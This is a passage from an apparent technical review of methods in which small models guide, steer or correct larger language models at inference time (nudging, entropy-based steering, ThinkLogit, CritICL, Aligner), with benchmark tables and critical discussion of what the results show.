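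The team chose this rule after comparing large models with their directly tuned versions. They called a position alignment-related if the tuned model's most probable token was not among the untuned model's top three. On grade-school mathematics with Llama-2-70B, a threshold of 0.5 identified over 80% of these positions while flagging only 11% of all positions. When the untuned model's most probable token had a probability below 0.1, the two models disagreed more than 90% of the time.

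The small model also has to predict suitable tokens where its help is needed. At alignment-related positions in mathematics answers, the large tuned model's most likely token was among the small tuned model's top three 83% of the time for Llama-2 and 88% for Gemma-2, but only 38% for OLMo. These figures were measured on the large tuned model's own text, so the same caution applies as with RAST's match rate.

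Nudging inserted about 10% of the tokens in most tests. With Llama-2-70B, its average score over 11 sets of questions was 57.9%, compared with 56.7% for the directly tuned model. With Gemma-2-27B, inserting about 5% of the tokens raised the average from 12.4% to 70.3%, closing 93% of the gap to direct tuning. The 12.4% is low partly because the untuned model often failed to answer. On one problem, it wrote step numbers with nothing after them until it ran out of space.

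Some gains involve more than getting the large model to give an answer. On a puzzle that requires joining the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% alone and its 2-billion-parameter guide scored 4.7%, but together they scored 86%, above the directly tuned model's 82%. Most inserted words were formatting or transitions, such as "Here" or "So, let's", but a phrase that starts a step-by-step solution can determine whether the large model reaches the right answer.

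Small differences in the inserted text can also make answers worse. When the small Llama model supplied only the token "Sure", the large model often completed it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. The method therefore inserts whole words. When a user asked for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y, a nudged Gemma-2 repeated its instructions, "You are a helpful assistant", although the small model alone had at least produced a compliment.

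Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, also use uncertainty to choose where to intervene, but their guide adjusts the large model's probabilities instead of generating text. The guide is a value model that predicts from a partial answer how good the finished answer will be. They trained it so that its average prediction over an answer matches a reward model's score for the whole answer, so individual tokens can receive different values. The guide scores the large model's ten most probable next tokens only at the selected positions, and the software then multiplies each token's probability by exp(β × value), where β sets the strength of the adjustment.

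The method intervenes when the entropy of the large model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, exceeds about 1.0, which is the uncertainty of a choice among roughly 2.7 equally likely tokens. Choosing positions by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, by how far back the model's attention reached, or by closeness to the start of the answer. Steering only the first tokens did well at low intervention rates on harmful requests, where the uncertain positions cluster early, but worse on general instructions, where they are spread through the answer.

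The best results generally came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% was usually enough to match choosing the best of eight complete answers, with about a quarter of the computation. Steering every token was sometimes worse than steering selectively. On AlpacaEval instructions, steering every token raised the untuned Qwen3-4B's average reward from 2.4 to 9.7, while selective steering raised it to 11.1. The developer's own tuned version scored 10.1. On harmful requests, selective steering did slightly worse than steering every token (15.5 against 16.0).

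In these tests the guide was as large as the model it steered. The team also tried a 4-billion-parameter guide on Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion, and a 3-billion one on a Llama model of 8 billion. Steering still worked, and the best results often required even fewer interventions, possibly because a smaller guide's scores contain more errors and are best used only where the large model has no strong preference. A smaller guide also reduces the compute needed for each intervention. However, these guides learned from the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the steered model was at most 3.5 times as large as its guide, so the experiment provides little evidence about much weaker guides.

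Uncertainty is convenient because the software can measure it from the large model without running a tuned version, but it misses confident mistakes. In *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO often changed predictions that the untuned model had been nearly certain about, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later in the answer. A model that is confident about complying with a dangerous request may never trigger the guide.

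### Does tuning only bring out what is already there?

Researchers often infer from such measurements that the large model already has the necessary knowledge and that tuning mainly teaches it how to answer. The token analyses in the original papers on adding score differences fit this view. In the proxy-tuning paper's tests on arithmetic word problems, steering an untuned Llama-2-13B raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right side, where it writes the result. On misleading questions, steering most increased the probability of words in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

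The difference between the two sides of the equations is real, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. If the untuned model already gives the correct result a probability of 0.95, steering can add at most 0.05, however much tuning has improved arithmetic. A small change may therefore mean only that the probability had little room to rise.

The emulated fine-tuning team instead compared the steered large model with the small tuned model, and found that the two gave similar probabilities to most tokens and very different ones to a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the large differences was in the number of calories. This is consistent with the small model supplying the form of the answer and the large one correcting some facts, but the team examined the pattern only by inspection. Letting the small tuned model draft the text sped up generation, which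 confirms that the two models often choose the same tokens.

Fei and colleagues also varied the sizes of the two models separately, and found that a larger untuned model helped a lot while a larger nudging model helped only marginally. That supports the idea that most of the ability came from pretraining, at least for Gemma-2 on the three tests they used. Their failure with Llama-3, however, shows that heavier tuning can add more than style.

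*Sparse but Critical* offers the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) mostly reorders tokens the untuned model already ranked highly. Where the untuned and RL-trained models' predictions differed substantially, the RL-trained model's most likely token was among the untuned model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO.

A model can rank every correct token among its top three and still be far from able to solve the problem. Choosing among three options at 38 places gives more than 10¹⁸ combinations, and the untuned model has no reliable way to pick a good one. Learning which option to choose at each place is arguably a large part of learning to reason, even if the possible steps were already available to the untuned model.

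Some of what steering adds may come from the small models. With up to 32 attempts per problem, RAST's steered 32-billion-parameter model found a correct answer more often than the untuned model on some tests, including MATH500 and AMC. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that combining the models also combines their knowledge. If so, the small pair supplied some of the ability, as well as bringing out what the large model already had.

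## Tests on mathematics, science and code with checkable answers

A judge that compares two answers can reward tone, layout and length, which a small tuned model can supply. On tasks with checkable answers, a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, so a fluent but wrong solution scores nothing. If a pair of small models improved only the style of a large model's answers, these scores would hardly rise.

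An answer's format can still affect its score, because the grading program has to find the answer before it can mark it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a short run of reinforcement learning mostly taught a model to put its answers in the required format. Scores on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, are also noisy because it has few problems. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024 repeatedly, and single runs scored from 60% to 80%. Judging by that spread, even an average over eight runs has a standard error of about two percentage points.

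### A 1.5-billion-parameter guide for a 32-billion-parameter model

Reasoning models write long solutions in which they check steps, back up and try other approaches. ThinkLogit, the method in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, is meant to bring out this behaviour in a large model without training it. At every token it computes the same sum as proxy-tuning, using a small reasoning model as the tuned model in the small pair.

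The large model is Qwen2.5-32B, and the small untuned model is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The small reasoning model, or guide, is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by training the small untuned model on 800,000 samples from its much larger reasoning model, R1. The steering strength λ is 1.

The paper first appeared in July 2025 with mathematics tests only, and a later version added science and code. Its six benchmarks are AIME 2024, AIME 2025, problems from the 2023 AMC contests, the hardest level of MATH500, GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the team sampled eight answers of at most 8,192 tokens each and averaged the scores.

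| Test | Large model alone | Guide alone | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit-DPO | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, level 5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
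| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 75.4 |

(ThinkLogit-DPO uses a guide with extra training, described below. The last two columns are fully trained 32-billion-parameter models. Their developers used 1,000 examples for s1.1-32B and 800,000 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.)

Steering raised the average from 35.0 to 42.5. By the paper's figures, that closes 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B and 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

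The science and code results are the most convincing. The guide is 8 points worse than the large model on GPQA and 12 points worse on LiveCodeBench, yet adding its score differences improved the large model by 5 or 6 points on each. Copying the guide's answers can't explain these gains. It may explain most of the gain on AIME 2025, where the steered model scores 11 points more than the large model alone but gets only one more answer right than the guide, out of 240.

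In one worked example, the two models together solved a problem that neither solved alone. The task was to find the value of a cubic polynomial at 5, given some facts about its remainders. Alone, the guide answered 100 and the large model answered 55. The steered model started to write a Python program, abandoned it with "Wait, this is not going to work", changed approach more than once and reached the correct answer, 15.

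The same habits can also derail a solution. In a game where players take one or four tokens from a pile, the steered model correctly worked out that 21 tokens is a winning position, then listed 21 among the losing ones. This error hid the pattern it was about to find, so it went back to working through the positions one at a time, which is impractical for piles of up to 2,024 tokens.

The limit of 8,192 tokens makes the guide look weaker than it is. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports AIME 2024 scores of 28.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter guide and 72.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, compared with 16.2% and 45.8% under this limit. Most of the difference is probably due to long solutions being cut off. The guide's 28.9% on its own is higher than the steered model's 22.5%, but the steered model might also improve with a higher limit, and nobody has published that comparison.

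With a larger guide, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the steered model did much better, reaching 35.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.9% on the AMC problems. The team doesn't report the guide's own scores under the same limit. DeepSeek measured the guide alone at 55.5% on AIME 2024, so it's unclear whether the large model added anything.

Steering cut the speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second when the three models ran in turn. Answers take longer mainly because the steered model writes about five times as much. At those speeds, an AIME 2025 answer takes about 13 minutes instead of two, although a model trained directly to reason would also write long answers.

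### Longer answers alone don't help

Since steering makes answers longer, the length itself might be what helps. To test this, the team forced the large model to keep writing by replacing its end-of-answer token with "Wait". The July 2025 version of *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* gives these results:

| Setting | AIME 2025 | Tokens per answer | AMC 2023 | Tokens per answer |
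|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 8.3 | 1,103 | 57.2 | 835 |
| Forced to continue | 7.1 | 8,003 | 49.1 | 7,990 |
| ThinkLogit, λ = 1 | 19.2 | 5,977 | 62.2 | 4,343 |
| Guided from the first token | 17.9 | 6,795 | 50.9 | 6,442 |
| λ = 0.5 | 5.8 | 4,282 | 36.6 | 2,399 |
| λ = 1.5 | 13.3 | 4,875 | 41.9 | 3,381 |

Forced answers were the longest and scored lower than the large model's ordinary answers. They often repeated the same conclusion. Putting one long worked solution in the prompt also made the answers longer and worse.

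The lower rows show that the method is sensitive to its settings. In this version, guidance began only after the first 100 tokens, because guiding every token could make the text repetitive. Without that delay, the AMC score fell below the unguided model's. The scores at guidance strengths of λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5 were also below the unguided model's, by 15 points or more. The later version of the paper nevertheless calls the method robust, because λ = 1 worked on every benchmark and pair of models without adjustment.

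Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the word "Wait" more directly. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning, using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer and the untuned one 0.3 times. But a rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas cut the untuned model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Accuracy evidently depends on where the model stops to check, which a fixed rule doesn't capture.

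However, style helps somewhat even here. Making the untuned model begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2% with no other help, recovering 35% of the gain from training.

### Training the guide on cases where the two models disagree

The guide learned to reason without any input from the large model it would later steer. ThinkLogit-DPO trains it further on two kinds of preference pair. In one, the large model's correct answer is preferred to the guide's wrong one, which should keep the guide from introducing errors where the large model is already right. In the other, the guide's correct answer is preferred to the large model's wrong one, which should make the guide more confident where the large model needs help.

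The team sampled five answers from each model to every question in the harder part of the MATH training set. This produced about 55,000 pairs, of which they used 10,000 chosen at random. Training took little compute because they used an adapter with 78 million weights.

The average over the four mathematics tests rose from 39.8 to 41.5. The code score fell from 54.1 to 52.4, still above the unguided 48.3. The team attributes the drop to the preference pairs, which all came from mathematics. This is plausible because the guide was right on 65% of the training questions and the large model on 43%, so nearly four fifths of the pairs taught the guide to overrule the large model. That is reasonable in mathematics but not in programming, where the large model is better than the guide. This can't fully explain the drop, though, because the large model is also better at science, where the score rose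 slightly.

Both kinds of pair seem necessary. On the AMC problems, the guide scored 62.2 without extra training and 63.7 with the full mixture. It scored 57.2 when trained only on pairs that favour the guide, and 51.9 when trained only on pairs that favour the large model. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers also did worse than no extra training, whether the answers came from the large model, the guide or R1. The test has only 40 problems, so the 1.5-point gain from the full mixture may be due to chance, but the ten-point drop from using only pairs that favour the large model probably isn't.

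### Other model families and guides trained by reinforcement learning

To use the Qwen guide with models that have other vocabularies, the team matched each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary, which needs doing only once per pair of vocabularies. The guide then improved Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct and LG's EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct on MATH500, with EXAONE gaining 25.9 points. These models were already tuned to answer questions, so the gains don't come from teaching them to do so. But DeepSeek measured the guide alone at 83.9% on MATH, and a large model that starts well below that can gain a lot by following it.

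The results with guides trained by reinforcement learning are weaker. One guide, trained on only one or two problems, raised Qwen2.5-32B from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 11.2% on AIME 2025. Another, DeepScaleR-1.5B, raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. In all four cases the steered model beat both the large model and the guide, but each gain is between four and seven extra correct answers out of 240, which is within the variation between repeated runs. In the RAST experiments, Ouyang and colleagues found bigger gains with small pairs closer in size to the large model. They also found that steering worked better the more closely the small pair's score differences resembled the large pair's.

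### Warning a large model about small models' mistakes

*CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, August 2026) uses small models to add text to the large model's prompt before it starts to write. It doesn't change the large model's scores, so it works through any interface that accepts text.

Three small Qwen models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, first answered about 15,000 training questions from GSM8K and MATH, five times each. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each wrong answer with up to five types of mistake, such as skipping a logical step or counting something twice, and wrote a short critique explaining the error and its fix. The critiques form a reusable library. For a new question, the large model's prompt includes up to five of the small models' mistakes with their critiques. In the "static" version, these examples show the model family's most common mistakes. In the "dynamic" version,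 the large model first predicts which mistakes it is likely to make on the question, and the software looks up matching examples.

The method assumes that models of different sizes make similar kinds of mistake. To check this, the researchers ranked the types of mistake by frequency and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The combined ranking of the three small Qwen models had a correlation of 0.91 with that of Qwen2.5-72B. For three small Llama models and Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was 0.88. Across families it was only 0.46 and 0.43, so mistakes that are common in any model don't fully explain the high correlations within families. The rankings only cover types of mistake, so two models could both be prone to sign errors without making them on the same questions.

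The table compares the static version with two ordinary techniques: five correct worked examples in the prompt, and a majority vote over five sampled answers.

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B: examples | Vote | CritICL | Llama-3.1-70B: examples | Vote | CritICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| MATH | 80.5 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 32.0 | 35.8 | 35.4 | 25.7 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
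| AIME 2024 | 23.0 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 22.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 24.6 | 16.2 | 18.7 | 20.7 |

CritICL clearly beats ordinary examples and roughly matches voting, while generating one answer instead of five. On Qwen2.5-72B, its lead over the best alternative is statistically significant on MATH and on the average of the five tests, but not on any other test alone. On graduate-level science questions, a library built from science mistakes raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 68.6% to 74.4%.

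Matching the examples to likely mistakes seems to matter. When the labels were shuffled so that the critiques no longer matched the types of mistake, Qwen2.5-72B scored 81.6% on MATH, about a third of the full method's gain over ordinary examples. The small models supply only the mistakes and GPT-4o-mini diagnoses them, so this isn't purely a case of weak models helping a strong one.

The scores are also open to doubt. The researchers report 26.5% and 24.6% on a 30-problem test, but they say they generated one answer per question without random sampling, which can only give multiples of 3.3%. The paper gives Llama-3.1-70B with CritICL 67.2% on MATH in one table and 76.1% in another. It also reports 42.1% on MATH for the tuned Qwen2.5-32B without examples, although the untuned version scored 68.6% on MATH500 in the RAST experiments. Until someone reproduces the accuracy gains, the correlations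 within families are probably the more interesting result.

All the scores in this section were modest even when published. In January 2025, six months before the first ThinkLogit results, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, and the leading models have improved greatly since. CritICL's 26.5% on AIME 2024 was published in August 2026, but for a model released in 2024. Steering has improved older models' scores on these tests, but nobody has shown that it helps a current leading model.

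### New ability, or ability the large model already had?

A model that fails a problem once may still solve it on the tenth attempt, so researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As k grows, the steered model should keep its lead if steering adds ability, but the unsteered large model should catch up if steering only makes rare successes more common.

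With eight attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-32B solved 40% of the AIME 2024 problems on its own, 50% with ThinkLogit and 60% with ThinkLogit-DPO. The July 2025 version of the paper concluded that the method broadens the range of problems the model can solve. The later version tested up to 16 attempts on AIME 2025, where ThinkLogit-DPO led by about 17 percentage points, or five problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared untuned models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the untuned ones overtook them after tens or hundreds. Sixteen attempts are therefore too few to show which model would solve more problems if given many more. On the Minerva mathematics test, an untuned 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

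Lucky guesses could produce the same crossover. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the untuned model's solutions to the AIME 2024 problems it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible.

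Their result for distillation was different. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions stayed ahead of its untuned version throughout. ThinkLogit's main guide was made the same way, so ThinkLogit's lead might well last too. In that case, part of the ability would come from R1 through the guide, rather than having been in the large model all along.

The evidence on whether reinforcement learning improves reasoning is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after training, and the untuned model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In the same study, much longer training modestly improved reasoning, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the marking ignored format. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that ordinary training may stall because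 a model gets no reward from problems it never solves, and so learns nothing from them. The paper argues that a planned sequence of problems can overcome this limit.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to plotting such a curve for steering. They used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time, and the untuned model's tokens elsewhere. With one attempt per problem, this recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the untuned one. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but falls just short of significance over the untuned one. The guiding model was as large as the one it guided, and nobody has yet published a curve covering this many attempts for a small pair.

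## Small models that rewrite finished answers, tested by preference judgments

A corrector rewrites the large model's finished answer and may replace any part of a good one with its own words. It can therefore do more damage than a guide, which picks among the large model's own continuations.

Trained correctors are older than the current interest in weak-to-strong methods. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes one that Welleck and colleagues built to improve another model's output over several passes. They tested it on mathematical programs, sentences that had to contain given words, and toxic text. When used on a larger model's output, it worked about as well as a corrector trained for that model. Ji and colleagues applied the idea to general chatbots' answers with their corrector, Aligner.

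### How Aligner learns to correct

The team had eight open models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, answer about 27,000 questions. After revision and filtering, this gave 50,000 triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Training then minimises

loss = − average of log μ(corrected answer | question, original answer)

where μ is the probability the corrector gives to a text. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the prompt contains the original answer as well as the question, along with an instruction to make the answer more helpful and harmless.

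There is a short argument for this loss. The large model and the corrector together form one system. The probability that the system gives a particular corrected answer is a sum over all the original answers that the large model might have written first. A sum of probabilities can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so

−log P(corrected | question) ≤ −log μ(corrected | question, original) − log π(original | question)

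where P belongs to the whole system and π to the large model. The last term doesn't depend on the corrector. Lowering the corrector's loss therefore lowers an upper limit on the loss of the whole system, without any access to the large model's weights.

Training starts with a warm-up in which the target is the original answer, so the corrector learns to copy answers before it learns to change them. Ji and colleagues tried using 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data for this. The warm-up improved the final corrector, but they found it hard to determine which amount was best.

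In one test case, a parent wrote that they had caught their daughter watching YouTube on her tablet after forbidding it. Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, advised taking away her tablet privileges. The software inserted the parent's message and this reply into the editing instruction, and the 7-billion-parameter corrector wrote a completely new reply. This second reply, the only one the parent would see, acknowledged the parent's anger, recommended an honest conversation about the rules, and suggested letting the daughter earn her privileges back.

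Correcting an answer may be easier than writing one because the large model has already supplied most of the content. The small model can copy whatever is right and has to learn only what people would want changed. Fu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SLMFix* by using reinforcement learning to train a half-billion-parameter model either to write or to repair programs in Ansible, a language for automating computer administration. When the model wrote programs from scratch, 49% passed an automatic validity check, compared with 94% when it repaired programs written by larger models. Some of those programs were already valid, so the comparison overstates the advantage of repairing, but the difference is large.

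### What the percentages measure

Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and used each on 11 large and small chatbots. For helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with the original. The paper's appendix defines the score as

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

If there were no draws, a score of 23.8% would therefore mean that the judges preferred the corrected answer 62% of the time and the original 38%. It doesn't mean that the answers became 23.8% better.

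| Test | 2B corrector, average | 7B, average | 13B, average | 7B on GPT-4 | 7B on Llama-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66.6 | 82.5 | 85.6 | 27.7 | 95.0 |
| Reasoning about dialogues | 36.4 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 6.2 | 70.1 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 17.0 | 27.6 | 22.4 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 19.7 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 25.8 | 2.4 |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 18.8 | 16.1 | 17.9 | 16.3 | −6.6 |
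| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 23.4 | 26.4 | 27.4 | 28.0 | 4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 4.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 | 9.1 |

The team used 700 questions each from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of questions that invite harmful answers. The empathy test consists of messages from people who are, for example, angry, proud or lonely.

The paper reports two averages for how much the 7B corrector improves helpfulness. The 68.9% in the abstract is the average for the empathy and dialogue tests, and the 21.9% in the main text is the average for the two safety sets. Both are correct, but the abstract's figure comes mostly from the empathy test, which measures sympathetic tone and was easy for the corrector to improve on. The average across all four tests is about 45%.

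Stronger models generally gained less. On the dialogue test, the 7B corrector scored 98.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.2% on GPT-4. On HarmfulQA, it made three models less helpful on balance: Llama-2-70B-Chat by 6.6%, Llama-2-7B-Chat by 5.7% and Vicuna-33B by 1.0%. Because the score subtracts losses from wins, the judges must have rated at least 46 of the 700 corrected Llama-2-70B-Chat answers worse than the originals, and probably many more. In the paper's results, GPT-4's truthfulness fell by 1.2%, although the paper says that the corrector improved GPT-4 on all five datasets. The drop is about ten of 817 questions and could be chance.

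The gain in harmlessness on GPT-4 is surprising because GPT-4 already refused most dangerous requests. Its short refusals are a likely reason. When a user asked for brothels in Tokyo, GPT-4 wrote only "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The 13B corrector turned this into a paragraph that warned against sex with minors, which the user hadn't mentioned, and suggested attending local events. The judge's instructions discouraged ties, so it usually had to choose between two refusals.

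Longer answers may also have contributed to the gains. Correction made GPT-4's answers 61% longer on average and Claude 2's more than three times as long, and Claude 2 had the largest helpfulness gains on both safety sets. However, the Llama-2 Chat models' answers became shorter and still improved in helpfulness on BeaverTails.

GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections in the training data and then helped judge the results, so it may have favoured a style the correctors had learned from it. The human evaluations make this less of a concern, though people can also like longer and warmer answers. In a double-blind comparison using the 2B corrector and four of the chatbots, people's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness were within four points of GPT-4's.

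One published example shows a corrector making a good answer worse. A user was proud of building a shelf from odd parts. Llama-2-70B-Chat congratulated them and offered to help with any concerns about stability. The 13B corrector copied the first three sentences, replaced the offer with an assurance that the shelf would be sturdy, and then added several rambling lines that became ungrammatical.

### Self-critique, direct tuning and an outside benchmark

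A large model can also revise its own answer if the user asks it to. Ji and colleagues compared the 7B corrector with two such methods, a plain request for self-critique and the revision prompts from Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

| Large model | Measure | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | 7B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 20.0 | 26.6 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 9.7 | 15.3 | 26.9 |
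| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | 20.0 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | 24.1 | 14.4 | 58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | Helpfulness | 5.0 | 12.8 | 15.4 |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | 7.7 | −11.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5 | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Harmlessness | 27.4 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The corrector came first in six of eight comparisons. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4, the strongest model, improved the helpfulness of its own answers more than the corrector did, which matters for the weak-to-strong claim. Asking a model to revise its own answer also takes no training, though it uses more of the large model's time.

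The team also tuned Alpaca-7B directly on the same data. Judges found Alpaca-7B's corrected answers more helpful than those of the directly tuned versions, by a net 23% against supervised fine-tuning, 24% against RLHF and 49% against DPO. On harmlessness, the corrected answers were clearly ahead only of RLHF's, by 22%. This is a good result for a method that doesn't change the large model, although it requires running a second model for every answer.

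On AlpacaEval 2.0, a 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-corrected win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, just above GPT-4o's 57.5%. The 3.3-point gain is close to the 3.6 points that weak-to-strong search averaged on the same benchmark with other models. Because the win rate is corrected for length, this result is the best evidence that longer answers aren't the whole explanation. The judge was again a version of GPT-4.

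### Where the corrector decides how much to change

Ji and colleagues studied how a 7B corrector chooses between copying and rewriting. They recorded its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, while it processed an original answer as the continuation and again while it processed the corrected one. They used the differences between the two sets of recordings to extract a single direction, a list of numbers that can be added to the activations.

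Adding or subtracting this direction changed how much the corrector rewrote, from copying the answer unchanged to revising it much more heavily than usual. The team measured this by edit distance, the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the correction, divided by the original's length. Edit distance rose almost linearly with the multiple of the direction added (R² of about 0.93), which is good evidence that the corrector contains something like a dial for the extent of rewriting.

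The paper also concludes that the early layers determine how strongly the corrector changes an answer, and that the middle and late layers make the correction. This conclusion is much less secure, because the published scans behind it cover only the first 20 tokens of two answers. Neither result shows that the corrector makes stronger corrections to the answers that need them.

### Using corrected answers to train the large model

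A corrected answer can also serve as training data, which removes the cost of running the corrector for every user. The team fine-tuned three models on answers that a corrector had improved. These are net scores against the same models before this training, averaged over the two safety sets:

| Model (corrector) | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B (7B) | Supervised | +14.0 | +63.7 |
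| Alpaca-7B (7B) | RLHF | −38.9 | +62.6 |
| Alpaca-7B (7B) | DPO | −51.3 | +57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B (7B) | Supervised | +28.4 | +59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B (7B) | RLHF | +21.6 | +43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B (7B) | DPO | −9.6 | +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B (13B) | Supervised | +8.2 | +61.6 |

Supervised training on the corrected answers improved both measures in all three models. RLHF and DPO, which treat the corrected answer as preferred to the original, often made the models safer by making them less informative. Ji and colleagues note that safety is the easier of the two to improve, because a simple refusal counts as safe.

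They present this as a small model correcting a strong one to produce labels for it. But according to a note under their results, Alpaca-7B wrote the original answers. If so, the 70-billion-parameter model learned from improved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, and the experiment doesn't test whether a small corrector can improve a large model's own answers enough for the large model to learn from them.

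In another experiment, the team gave a 7B model three rounds of preference tuning. Ordinary tuning made the model more helpful but left its answers unsafe. When a corrector supplied the preferred answers, both helpfulness and safety improved.

### Who is supervising whom?

The paper describes Aligner as weak-to-strong generalization. The corrector is smaller than most of the models it corrects, but it learned largely from corrections by stronger sources. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of them, human annotators 27% and Llama-2-70B-Chat 7%. The remaining 23% are presumably answers that needed no change. The 7B corrector is therefore partly passing on edits it learned from GPT-4 when it improves an answer from Llama-2-70B-Chat. Its improvements to GPT-4's answers may be edits that GPT-4 would have made if asked, since the self-critique results suggest that GPT-4 can make useful ones.

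This differs from the set-up of Burns and colleagues, in which a weaker model provided the strong model's only supervision. A small model that has learned to imitate an expert's edits is useful, but its success is little evidence of what a weak supervisor could do without the expert.

Ji and colleagues also trained correctors on existing preference datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, in which Alpaca-7B, rather than a stronger model, wrote both answers to every question. Judges still preferred Alpaca-7B's corrected answers to those of a version tuned with RLHF on the same data, by about 9% on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also preferred the corrected answers to those of a DPO version, by 33% on helpfulness and 27% on harmlessness. So a corrector can learn from comparisons between ordinary answers, without an expert to write better ones.

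That answers the objection about GPT-4's corrections, but this experiment corrected Alpaca-7B, the same model that had written the training answers. The tests on much stronger models used the corrector trained on GPT-4's edits. Training a corrector only on weak models' answers and then applying it to a much stronger model would support the paper's claim far better than either experiment does alone.

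The origin of the edits may hardly matter for tone and safety, because people can tell a kind answer from a rude one however capable the model is. This argument is reasonable for the chatbot answers in these tests, but it doesn't hold when the person or small model can't tell which answer is better.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects an answer while it is being written instead of after it is finished. The large model writes one sentence, and the small model copies or rewrites it. The large model then continues from the corrected text, so an early correction can affect everything that follows. The method needs an interface that lets the large model continue a partly written answer.

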